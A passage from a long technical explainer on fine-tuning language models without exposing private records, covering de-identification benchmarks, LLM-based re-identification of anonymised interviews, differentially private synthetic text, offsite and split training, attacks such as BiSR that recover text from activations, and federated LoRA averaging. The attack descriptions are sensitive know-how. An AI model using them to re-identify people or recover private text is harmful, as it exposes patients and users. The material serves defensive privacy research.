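| Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% |
| Children's cancer notes | OpenMed PII | 19.9% |
| Children's cancer notes | Stanford TiDE | 24.1% |
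| Business documents | Microsoft's Presidio | 3% |
| Business documents | Google's detector | 7% |
| Business documents | Amazon's detector | 23% |
| Business documents | Microsoft's Azure language service | 30% |

DeidSharp, Burkin's open-source toolkit, runs on a single workstation. It combines fixed patterns, a model trained on clinical notes and a local copy of Google's Gemma 4, and removes anything that any of them flags. Gemma only lists the identifiers it finds, and the program ignores any that aren't in the note, so Gemma can't rewrite the text.

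DeidSharp is thorough, but nearly half of what it removed from the nursing notes wasn't an identifier. A more selective setting raised precision from about 54% to 83% but missed 3.5% of identifiers. Having the language model check its own findings was a worse way to gain precision, because in Burkin's development tests the model discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

Most of the identifiers missed in the discharge summaries were names. An earlier anonymisation had left blanks in these summaries, which Burkin had to fill with invented details, so the miss rates could differ on untouched notes.

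A hospital needs to adapt its detector to its own identifiers, as the cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital show. Palacios and colleagues gave Sonnet the 18 kinds of identifier listed in HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule. Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local, such as "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation, and the names of its buildings. When the instructions named the main types of local identifier, Sonnet caught 48 of those 61. TiDE probably did worse than it would in normal use, because the team turned off its search for each patient's known details.

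Palacios and colleagues ran Sonnet through Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement. A hospital that did the same to remove identifiers would still be sending its original notes to a provider. To keep those notes in-house, the hospital would have to run the detector there too.

Published miss rates may also be too low, because they depend on people having marked every identifier correctly. The language models in the Texas study flagged 414 possible identifiers that the human annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, and all were real. The reviewers in step 4 could also miss identifiers.

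A low miss rate doesn't show how serious the misses are. *ClinFly*, a tool for medical reports that aren't in English, removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 reports. Three of the six it missed were place names, but the other three were the maiden names of patients' mothers.

A company's name is also a poor guide to how well its tools work. Microsoft's Azure language service came last on Social Security numbers, but its separate service for medical records did much better. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, that service had the best overall score of nine systems and approached clinicians' performance on records from a UK hospital group. A client should test the exact product on its own text.

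A detector with 99% recall still leaves many identifiers in a large file. If each of the 50,000 notes has ten, about 5,000 of the 500,000 identifiers remain. If the misses were random, about 4,800 notes would contain at least one. Because patients average about six notes each, nearly half of the 8,000 patients would have a real identifier left in the file. But a detector that misses an unusual surname will often miss it every time, so the misses would probably affect fewer patients but expose each of them more.

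Ten identifiers per note may also be too low an estimate, since Burkin's discharge summaries averaged 59. At that density, 99% recall would leave about 29,000 identifiers in the hospital's file, and DeidSharp's measured miss rate would leave about 138,000.

### Why a note without names can still identify someone

Even if the detector finds all ten identifiers in Margaret Ellison's note, the new version still describes a 71-year-old woman who leads her town's handbell choir and whose sister has just married. Changing the hospital's name doesn't hide the area from the provider, because the provider knows what hospital group uploaded the file. Many people in the town would recognise her, and a language model with web search might find the choir's website.

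Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well models can identify people from interviews with the names removed. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best five set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

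Wen and Li took a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, and used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities, such as organisations and places. At least one of 12 set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

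Everyone in the test that produced the 85.3% figure had a presence on the web, and the sample left out interviews that no model had solved, so the figure isn't an estimate for patients. Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real anonymised interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived their checks, but they had no list of the true identities to confirm them.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 hospital notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone in New York. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. Finally, they searched a database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

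At best, this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as guessing the most common values. The same rate would expose about 27 of the hospital group's 8,000 patients. The test assumed that the attacker had a complete patient database, which few outsiders have. But it ignored details like the handbell choir, which a real attacker would use to narrow the list.

Removing identifiers took away little information about where patients lived. The model's AUC for predicting a patient's borough was 0.83 with the original notes and 0.78 with the de-identified ones. With the diagnosis alone, it was 0.59, slightly better than guessing. A hospital can't remove the diagnosis from a discharge note without making the note useless for training.

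It can remove the choir and the wedding, since a model can learn to draft notes without them. Wen and Li tuned a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model to find passages like these. Deleting the passages it flagged reduced the attacking models' average success rate from 75.1% to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% after Presidio's masking. The hospital could run a similar model locally after the four steps above. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the cleaned file may still count as personal data.

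### Tuning a local model and sampling from it

Synthetic text consists of records that a model writes to resemble real ones. If the process that produces them satisfies differential privacy (DP), the DP guarantee covers both the synthetic file and any model a provider tunes on it, because later computation on the file can't weaken the guarantee.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) describes DP fine-tuning as the main way to make such text. The hospital downloads a small open-weight model and puts a short label before each real record, such as "Cardiology, irregular heartbeat". It tunes the model with DP-SGD on its own machines, then gives it the same labels and has it write a new record for each one. Hosted tuning needs pairs of prompts and answers, so the model must write an invented chart as well as the note.

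Margaret Ellison's record might very slightly help the model learn that older patients with an irregular heartbeat often go home on apixaban. A synthetic note could then describe a 68-year-old man with palpitations who starts the same drug. It almost certainly wouldn't mention a handbell choir, because DP-SGD hides details that appear in only one patient's record.

The provider sees the synthetic charts and notes, including their labels, but not the real records, the gradients or the local model. If the hospital bases the number of synthetic records for each label on real patient counts, it should also add noise to those numbers. Otherwise, a label with a single record could reveal that one patient had the condition.

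The hospital should again protect whole patients. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that protecting single paragraphs makes the results look better but weakens the guarantee.

A hospital that has tuned a local model this way may not need the provider if that model already drafts good notes. Synthetic text is useful when the hosted model is much more capable than anything the hospital can run.

### Private Evolution

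Private Evolution doesn't require the client to train anything. A 2023 paper introduced it for images (*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*), and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted it to text. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital asks a hosted model to write 200 discharge notes, using a generic prompt with no patient data.
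2. On the hospital's own machines, an embedding model converts every real and invented note into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each real note counts as one vote for the invented note closest to it. Margaret Ellison's might vote for a note about a 70-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat.
3. The program adds random noise to every vote count.
4. It picks notes at random, favouring those with high noisy counts, and asks the hosted model to write variations on them.
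5. The hospital repeats steps 2 to 4, often for about ten rounds, and uses the final notes as its training file.

The provider sees the generic prompt, the notes its own model wrote, and which of those notes the hospital sent back for variations. The hospital's selection depends on real patients, but the noise limits what it can reveal about any one patient. The embedding model must run locally, because a hosted one would receive every real note.

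The noise limits how many candidates the hospital can use. If each patient gets one vote per round, ten rounds at a total ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁵ require noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes in each count. With 200 candidates, the 8,000 votes average 40 per candidate, so the popular ones stand out. The average drops to four with 2,000 candidates, which is too few to distinguish from the noise.

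The keyboard maker is in a better position, with 100,000 phones that would give 2,000 candidates an average of 50 votes each. Each phone could select a candidate without uploading its user's messages.

Private Evolution can also be much faster. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) cites a finding that DP fine-tuning takes more than ten times as long. But voting can only select from text the outside model can already write. If that model's training data didn't include the hospital's format, it may not produce any candidates that look much like a real note.

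### What models learn from synthetic text

In *ContinuousBench* (2026), Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues tested whether DP synthetic text can teach a model new facts. One test used about 200,000 documents on invented, Pokémon-like creatures, and another used a similar number of recent news articles. The questions covered facts that appeared in about 200 documents for the creatures and at least 200 for the news, so DP didn't have to hide them. The same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote the synthetic text and then learned from it. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly:

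| Training text | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, without DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text generated without differential privacy (DP) was almost as good as the original text, but adding DP removed most of the benefit, even at ε = 100, which offers practically no formal protection. Private Evolution did no better. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on its text at ε = 10 answered 0.2% of the creature questions, compared with 1.0% before training.

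The problem was mostly the DP training itself. When Liu and colleagues tuned the model with DP directly on the original documents, it did only slightly better. The synthetic documents still looked fairly realistic, because DP had preserved much of the style and structure but few of the facts. On a measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 is the best possible score, the creature documents scored 0.83 without DP and 0.73 at ε = 10.

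This is less of a problem for the hospital than it looks, because the hospital mainly wants the model to learn a format, and the facts about each patient will be in the chart the clinician enters. A client that wants the model to memorise treatment protocols would have a bigger problem, but it may be able to upload the protocols unchanged if they contain no personal data.

Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) got better results with real discharge notes in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*. They split each note into up to six sections and extracted the medical terms from each. They then tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with DP to write a section from its terms, using 122,000 notes and ε values from 2 to 8. They report that models trained on the synthetic notes did about as well as models trained on real ones on tasks such as predicting diagnosis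 codes.

This method's guarantee covers single notes, not patients. One version prompts the model with the exact terms from real notes, and more than half of the notes had at least one term that appeared in no other note. A hospital that copies the method should use the safer version, which adds noise to the terms first.

### Synthetic text without differential privacy

Because DP lowers quality so much, the hospital might leave it out and have a model rephrase every note instead, but each rephrased note would still describe one real patient. The model might change "choir" to "bell-ringing group", for example, and Margaret Ellison would be about as easy to find as before. Rephrased notes can still be useful for training. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), they worked about as well as the originals for training models on three prediction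 tasks, though scores for assigning diagnosis codes fell by 4% to 10%.

Sampling new notes from a model tuned without DP breaks the direct link between each real note and a synthetic one, but the synthetic notes still leak information about the real ones. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on movie reviews and on news items, after adding invented records, called canaries, 12 times each. The model then generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. The attacker saw only these texts and had to judge which canaries had been in the training data.

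The most successful attack counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in the synthetic text. It used these counts to estimate how likely the canary's wording was, and compared the result with estimates from other models' synthetic text. Its AUC reached 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker who could query the tuned model for probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to appear roughly 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as it was through the model.

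The synthetic text didn't reproduce whole canaries. Most of their four-word sequences never appeared in it, and the attack relied on small shifts in word patterns. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic text can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, but not that it usually copies records. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic records may also be near-copies of real ones. The hospital can search its synthetic file for long passages that match real notes, but finding none wouldn't rule out a leak through word patterns.

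*Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) argues that people with rare combinations of characteristics face the greatest risk. The canary experiment only partly supports this. Very strange canaries left little trace, because the model rarely wrote anything like them. Canaries that began like an ordinary review and then became unusual were easier to detect than ones that were moderately unusual throughout (AUC 0.76 versus 0.67). A note about a rare disease fits this riskier pattern because it starts with the same headings as every other note.

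### Rare cases are the first to vanish

DP protects patients with rare diseases by keeping their details out of the synthetic text, so a model trained on that text can't learn much about those diseases. On facts about the invented creatures that appeared in only one document, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.8% after training on DP synthetic text, about the same as with no training. DP is supposed to hide facts that rare, but in the news test, DP synthetic text began to help only when a fact appeared in about 600 articles. If the hospital has 40 patients with a rare heart condition, its synthetic notes will probably contain little that is specific to them.

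That is a serious drawback if those 40 patients are the reason for tuning. A general model can already write a reasonable note about a common condition, and may need tuning only for the unusual ones. Raising ε until the rare cases reappear would undermine the privacy protection, because these patients are also the easiest to recognise.

The hospital's clinicians could instead write the rare cases themselves. They could invent fifty charts and notes, the number of examples OpenAI suggests starting with, and cover the rare heart condition in as much detail as they liked. They would have to avoid basing an example on a patient they remember, but the provider would receive no patient's record, and the hospital wouldn't need to add noise.

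## Tuning without sending the text

Cleaning the records or replacing them with synthetic ones can remove things the model needed to learn. The client can instead keep the original records on its own machines and do part of the training there. This suits a client that won't share its data and a provider that won't share its weights. The two exchange pieces of the model in offsite-tuning, and the numbers the model computes partway through in split training.

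### How offsite-tuning works

A large language model is a stack of similar layers, each working on the numbers that the previous layer produced. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed giving the client the two ends of the stack and a cut-down copy of the middle:

1. The provider sets aside the first two and last two layers for the client to train.
2. It shrinks the middle by dropping layers at regular intervals. For OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the 28 middle layers become 18. If it has the computing power, the provider also trains this smaller middle on public text to imitate the full one.
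3. It sends the client the end layers and the smaller middle, which together act as a stand-in for the full model.
4. The client trains the end layers on its own records. The middle doesn't change, but the client needs it to compute the gradients.
5. The client returns the trained end layers, and the provider plugs them into the full model.

The gradients are only approximate, because they come from a different middle than the one the tuned layers will finally work with. For the method to succeed, the plugged-in model must beat the untuned model, or the tuning was pointless. It must also beat the tuned stand-in, or the client could just use that and never return anything. Xiao and colleagues also wanted it to perform nearly as well as the full model does after ordinary fine-tuning.

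*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan et al., 2024) builds a better stand-in by estimating which layers matter most. It repeatedly replaces half of the layers with tiny networks and measures how well the model still predicts public text. Layers that remain in the better-performing versions get higher importance scores. The client then trains the most important layers, wherever they are in the stack, and the tiny networks replace the least important ones. The provider also compresses part of each remaining middle layer, which makes the stand-in less useful on its own.

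The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests.

| Model | Method | Untuned | Tuned stand-in | Plugged-in model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Original (2023) | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| GPT2-XL | ScaleOT (2024) | 41.9% | 45.0% | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | Original (2023) | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | ScaleOT (2024) | 42.5% | 46.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
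| OPT-6.7B | Original (2023) | 48.4% | 35.6% | 53.0% | – |
| OPT-6.7B | ScaleOT (2024) | 48.4% | 49.5% | 55.5% | – |

Both conditions hold in every row. Even after tuning, the original stand-in for OPT-6.7B did worse than the untuned full model, yet the layers trained with it still improved the full model. Yao and colleagues describe their results as nearly lossless, but only the results for the two smaller models support this, because neither paper gives a full fine-tuning score for OPT-6.7B.

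The loss was also larger than average on WebQuestions, the open-ended test where the models had the most to learn. Full fine-tuning raised GPT2-XL's accuracy from 1.5% to 26.4%, while the original offsite-tuning reached 19.9% and ScaleOT 21.2%. Drafting a discharge note is probably closer to this test than to multiple choice.

*PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) ran ScaleOT on two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, to compare it with the paper's own method. When sorting short financial statements, ScaleOT with Llama-3 was about as accurate as that method, which scored 95.3%. But sorting statements is much easier than writing notes, and both models are far smaller than the largest ones that providers now host.

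Size is a serious obstacle. Xiao and colleagues found that about a third of the middle layers can be enough, but acknowledged that this would still be huge for a model like GPT-3. For a model with a trillion parameters, a third of the weights would need about 670 gigabytes at two bytes each, plus extra memory for training, which few hospitals could provide.

Offsite-tuning also doesn't protect queries. The provider runs the finished model, so it receives every chart as plain text. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) tested a version in which the client keeps the trained layers at both ends of the model and sends the provider only the numbers that the first few layers produce. This changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point, but those numbers can still reveal the text.

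### How split training works

Split training uses the real middle layers instead of a stand-in, so the client and provider have to work together on every batch:

1. The client runs the first few layers on its notes and sends the provider the results, called activations. These are lists of numbers, one list per token.
2. The provider runs the middle layers and sends back their activations.
3. The client runs the last layers, compares the predictions with the real next tokens and computes the loss.
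4. The gradients travel back along the same route, and each side can update its own layers.

In some versions, including PrivTune, the provider also runs the last layers. It sends the predictions to the client, which works out the loss.

The client needs much less memory than it would for the whole model. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the client's share of a 3-billion-parameter model on a small 8-gigabyte device, where its weights took up 2.7 gigabytes. That is still a lot of memory for a keyboard app on an ordinary phone.

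The network traffic can be heavy. Suppose a chart and its note have 1,000 tokens, and each activation has 4,096 numbers of two bytes. One transfer would then be about 8 megabytes, though the text itself is only a few kilobytes. Training needs four transfers per note, two for activations and two for gradients, so each pass through the hospital's 50,000 notes would move about 1.6 terabytes. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests with OPT-1.3B, split training moved 326 gigabytes, while offsite-tuning moved 3.5 gigabytes.

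### Recovering text from activations

The provider can often turn activations back into text. The model first looks up each token in a table that gives it a fixed list of numbers. If the client sent these lists, the provider could find each one in its own copy of the table and recover the note word for word.

After a few more layers, each token's activations also depend on the words around it, so a simple lookup works less well. The provider can instead train a decoder to recover text from activations. It can generate as many training pairs as it wants by running other medical text through its copy of the client's layers. It then applies the decoder to the hospital's activations, and can improve the recovered text by searching for wording that would also produce the gradients it received.

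BiSR, a published attack, combines these methods. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it recovered the training text from ordinary split training with a ROUGE-L score of 0.85 to 0.94. ROUGE-L measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Giving the client more layers can help, but it isn't enough protection on its own. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3 on film reviews without added noise, the average success rate of three simpler attacks fell from 82.6% with three layers on the client's side to 52.1% with five. But Jin and colleagues also gave the client the first five layers, and BiSR still recovered almost all the text, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.95 to 1.00 across four models and three datasets.

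### Why keeping the labels doesn't help

In many kinds of machine learning, the label (the right answer for a training example) reveals little about the input. For example, nobody can reconstruct a photo from the label "cat". But a language model's labels are the input text itself, shifted by one token. To learn from "discharged on apixaban", the model has to predict "on" after reading "discharged", then "apixaban" after reading "on".

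The provider can therefore run the activations forwards through the middle and last layers and read the model's prediction at each position, rather than work backwards from them. If the predictions are good, they reveal most of the note. The client can keep the last layers to itself, but fine-tuning changes them so little that the provider's original copy usually works almost as well.

Jin and colleagues tried this simple forward run on conversations about mental health and got a ROUGE-1 of 0.65 to 0.71 without training a decoder. The same method scored only about 0.12 on short banking requests, although BiSR recovered those almost perfectly.

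This also makes random noise a poor defence. Noise strong enough to stop the provider from predicting the next token also stops the model from learning to predict it. As tuning improves the model, the provider's predictions improve too. When Jin and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the activations, BiSR's scores stayed at 0.95 to 1.00. The noise also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at sorting customer requests into 150 types from 83.6% to 60.2%, slightly below its accuracy without tuning.

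### Three newer defences

**PrivTune** (December 2025) adds noise mainly in a chosen direction, rather than equally in all directions. For each token, the client's program finds the tokens with the most similar representations, and others that are related only through a chain of neighbours. It then calculates a change that moves the token's representation away from the first group and towards the second. For example, "apixaban" might move away from other blood thinners and towards a word only loosely connected with them. The program adds random noise around that change, and is designed to add less to tokens that matter more for the task.

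On blog posts, the aiming improved both privacy and accuracy. Random noise alone cut attack success from 79.8% to 11.8% and accuracy from 98.3% to 88.1%, while the complete method cut attack success to 8.8% and accuracy only to 92.4%.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, April 2026) describes **PPFT**, in which the client runs a small separate model that turns the prompt into one list of numbers per token. The client averages these lists in groups of four, adds noise and sends the result to the provider. The provider's model has already learned from public text to process such averages in place of words. The client uses the same method for queries after tuning, so the provider never sees a prompt in plain text.

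But the client sends the target answers in plain text during tuning. For the hospital, these are the discharge notes, so PPFT would give the provider the text the hospital wants to protect. PPFT would better suit an insurer whose prompts are private claims and whose answers are just categories.

**PrivPair** (September 2026), proposed by Jin and colleagues, uses a matched pair of small networks that stay with the client. One changes the activations before they go to the provider, and the other repairs what comes back from the middle layers. The client trains the pair on public text to make the provider's forward run fail while keeping the input to the client's last layers close to normal. Because the client can undo most of the damage, it can distort the activations far more than it could with noise alone. The middle layers stay fixed, since they would otherwise learn from distorted input.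 The whole process took about 40% longer than undefended split training.

Each row of this table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset. The recovery figures use different measures, so they aren't comparable between rows.

| Method | Task | Recovery without defence | Recovery with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivTune | Judging film reviews | 82.6% attack success | 8.3% attack success | 96.3% | 89.8% |
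| PPFT | Diagnosing invented patients | – | ROUGE-L up to 0.44 | 92.8% | 59.2% |
| PrivPair | Sorting banking requests | ROUGE-1 of 0.97 | ROUGE-1 of 0.08 | 70.9% | 66.4% |

PPFT lost less accuracy on two medical datasets and one legal dataset, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 92.9% without noise and 35.5% without tuning on those subjects. PrivPair's recovery score rose to 0.27 on the mental-health conversations, which are longer than banking requests and more like discharge notes.

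### Which attacks the defences faced

A low recovery rate means little if the attacker in the test didn't adapt to the defence. PrivTune's tests assume that the provider doesn't know how the client alters the data, which is hard to rely on because the method is public and the provider would probably supply the software. Liu and colleagues also didn't report a test against the BiSR attack, which defeated the simpler noise methods in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

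Yoon and colleagues gave PPFT a tougher test by training the attacker on data with the same noise. This raised its score on the diagnosis questions to 0.44, from below 0.25 when it trained on clean data. Much of the higher score came from standard wording that all the prompts share, such as "has a history of", and the attacker often got the patient's age, sex and symptoms wrong. Averaging 16 tokens at a time instead of four reduced the score to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on the legal questions from 90.5% to 76.3%.

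Jin and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but not of the client's two small networks. They didn't retrain BiSR's decoder on the altered activations, arguing that the provider couldn't match those activations to their text. But a hospital might accidentally make some matches possible if every note begins with the same headings. The provider would then know part of the text behind each set of activations and could start training a decoder from that. The experiments don't show how much text such a decoder could recover.

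### What the formal guarantees cover

PrivPair has no formal guarantee. PrivTune and PPFT use a relative of DP in which the protection depends on how similar two inputs are. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output y, it requires

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

where M is the method that adds the noise and d is the distance between the two inputs. Similar inputs are hard to tell apart, but very different ones may be easy to distinguish. An ε here doesn't mean the same as an ε for DP-SGD, and it covers what the client sends, not what the finished model remembers.

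PPFT's main tests use ε = 75. The client scales each list of numbers to a length of 1, so two lists can be up to 2 apart, and the limit on the ratio is e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. A limit this high rules out practically nothing. Changing one word can also affect several lists, which weakens the limit further.

The noise can still make recovery difficult. The small model produces lists of 1,024 numbers, and at ε = 75 the noise typically has about 14 times the magnitude of the list it hides. But the noise is spread over as many directions as the list has numbers, so its typical size in any one direction is only about 0.43 times the list's magnitude. The provider's model can learn to pick out the signal, and a better attacker might too.

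PrivTune was tested with ε as low as 10, but the standard proof of its guarantee doesn't apply, because that proof requires the same spread of noise for every token and PrivTune varies the spread with each token's importance. Extreme noise values can then be vastly more likely for one token than for another, which breaks the limit set by ε. Liu and colleagues say the guarantee still holds, but they don't address this problem. A client should therefore judge all three methods by the attacks they have resisted.

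### What the provider has at the end

In offsite-tuning, the provider receives layers trained on the notes, but never the notes themselves or their activations. For GPT2-XL, these layers have 123 million weights, about seven times as many as the hospital's LoRA adapter, and they could memorise names and phone numbers in the same way. Xiao and colleagues left open whether someone could reconstruct a client's data from these layers.

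The client can return much less. When Xiao and colleagues used LoRA on the end layers, they trained only 410,000 weights, and the plugged-in model predicted text just as well. An adapter that small could still memorise phone numbers. The client could also train the end layers with DP-SGD, adding the noise on its own machines so that the privacy guarantee would hold against the provider as well as the model's users. These papers don't measure how much that would reduce the model's quality.

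Split training leaves the provider in a similar position. With PrivPair, the client uploads its trained first and last layers, so the provider ends up with a complete tuned model. The two small networks hide the notes during training, but they don't stop the tuned model from repeating them later. PrivPair also doesn't protect the uploaded updates, which can themselves reveal text. In Shi and colleagues' version of offsite-tuning, the trained layers stay with the client, so the provider doesn't get a model that has memorized patient data. The provider still receives activations from every query, and BiSR recovered text from these with a ROUGE-L of 0.20 to 0.38.

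A hospital may have trouble buying a service that uses these methods, because the hosted services described earlier all receive readable text or tokens. It would have to ask a provider for a special arrangement. Yao and colleagues note that some software for federated training already includes offsite-tuning, but a client can't use it on a closed model unless the provider prepares the stand-in. The provider has a reason to refuse, since nobody has shown that a client couldn't use the stand-in to rebuild much of the original model. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so a client with enough hardware can tune it in-house and doesn't need these methods.

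## Federated fine-tuning

An organisation with enough hardware to tune an open-weight model may still have too little data. Suppose the hospital group's three hospitals are separate legal bodies that are not allowed to pool their records. They have 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000 discharge notes, and the smallest may have treated only a handful of patients with a rare heart condition. Similarly, the keyboard maker's 100,000 phones together hold plenty of messages, but each phone has only what its owner typed.

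Federated fine-tuning lets participants such as hospitals or phones train one model together. Each participant keeps its records and sends only model updates to a coordinator, which combines them. The coordinator could be a model provider, the maker of a phone keyboard app or one of the hospitals.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Every participant first gets a copy of the base model. Each round then has four steps:

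1. The coordinator picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current adapter.
2. Each participant trains the adapter on its own records.
3. Each participant sends back its trained adapter.
4. The coordinator averages the adapters, giving more weight to participants with more records, and uses the result to start the next round.

If participant k has nₖ records and the participants in the round have n in total, the average is

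W = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Wₖ

In this average, the largest hospital has a weight of 0.6, the second 0.3 and the smallest 0.1. If training raises one number in the adapter by 0.010 at the largest hospital and 0.004 at the second, and lowers it by 0.002 at the smallest, that number rises in the shared adapter by 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.004 − 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.007. *FISGuard* (2026) describes the same cycle for language models, with rounds continuing until the shared model converges.

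In the simplest version, each participant computes one gradient from one batch and sends it to the coordinator. Training for longer between rounds reduces network traffic, but the participants' adapters diverge more before the coordinator averages them.

The main reason to use LoRA in federated fine-tuning is to reduce network traffic. At two bytes per weight, a full update of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, while an adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes. Each participant downloads and uploads one copy per round, so 100 rounds would move 3.2 terabytes per participant with full updates and 16 gigabytes with adapters. Either way, each participant also has to download the 16-gigabyte base model once.

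### Why averaging LoRA matrices separately is wrong

LoRA adds the product BA to a weight matrix, so the coordinator should average the participants' products. The shortcut of averaging the B and A matrices separately and multiplying the averages gives a different result.

Suppose two participants have equal weight and each matrix is a single number. The first has B = 1 and A = 2, so its product is 2. The second has B = 3 and A = 0, so its product is 0. The correct result is the mean of the two products, which is 1. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 and 1, and their product is 2, twice the correct value.

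The shortcut goes wrong because it also multiplies each participant's B by the other's A. For two participants with equal weight, the correct average minus the shortcut's result is

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) / 4

In the example, this is −2 × 2 / 4 = −1. The error disappears if both participants have the same A or the same B. It tends to grow as their matrices diverge, which happens when the participants' records differ or when they train for longer between rounds. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that the shortcut, known as FedIT, often performs poorly with differing data and with noise. Noise is a particular problem for a client that wants differential privacy (DP), because multiplying the two matrices also multiplies the noise added to each.

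### Freezing, stacking and other repairs

Researchers have proposed many repairs. This table draws on the comparisons in that paper, *FLoRIST* (2025) and *FedRot-LoRA* (2026).

| Method | How it combines the adapters | Correct average? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Averages A and B separately | No | The error described above |
| FFA-LoRA | Fixes A at the same starting values for everyone and averages B | Yes | May learn more slowly and fit the task less closely |
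| FLoRA | Stacks all the participants' matrices into one larger adapter | Yes | The adapter grows with the number of participants |
| FlexLoRA | Averages the products, then compresses the result | Yes, before compression | Heavy computation on full-size matrices |
| FedEx-LoRA | Averages A and B separately, then sends a correction | Yes | Each correction is as large as the full weight matrix |
| FedSA-LoRA | Averages A, while each participant keeps its own B | Not applicable | Produces no single shared model |

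Freezing A works because A₁ − A₂ is a factor in the error formula, and it is zero when every client has the same A. Freezing A also halves the traffic, from 80 megabytes to 40 in the example above.

Stacking avoids averaging the matrices. In the two-participant example, the coordinator puts ½ × 1 and ½ × 3 side by side as the new B, and 2 above 0 as the new A. Their product is ½ × 2 + 1½ × 0 = 1, which is correct. Participants can also use different ranks, which helps if one hospital has weaker hardware. But ten hospitals with rank-16 adapters would produce a rank-160 adapter, so each would download 800 megabytes per round instead of 80. A thousand phones would produce an adapter with a nominal rank of 16,000, but a matrix with 4,096 rows can't have a rank above 4,096.

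Stacking is also less private than averaging, because each hospital receives the others' individual matrices instead of a mix. With only two hospitals, even averaging protects little, because each can work out the other's adapter from the average and its own.

Newer methods are mostly designed to keep the correct average while shrinking what the coordinator sends back. FLoRIST compresses the stacked matrices without first building the full-size product. *FraQ* (2026) lists several others, including one that alternates which matrix it freezes. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), each participant alternates between training B and training A, clipping its gradients and adding noise during training. *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026) points out that the compression methods it reviews apply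 one fixed rank or threshold throughout the model, even though the amount of useful information differs from layer to layer.

These comparisons don't establish one best method for every task. For the hospitals, freezing A is a sensible first choice because it gives the correct average, sends the least data and doesn't pass one hospital's matrices to another. It also works easily with secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. If the drafts aren't good enough, the hospitals can try one of the more demanding repairs.

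### How a server reads text from gradients

The records never leave the hospitals, but the coordinator receives model updates computed from them and can sometimes use these to recover the text. This attack, called gradient inversion, doesn't require the coordinator to break any rules, since the normal procedure already gives it both the model and the updates.

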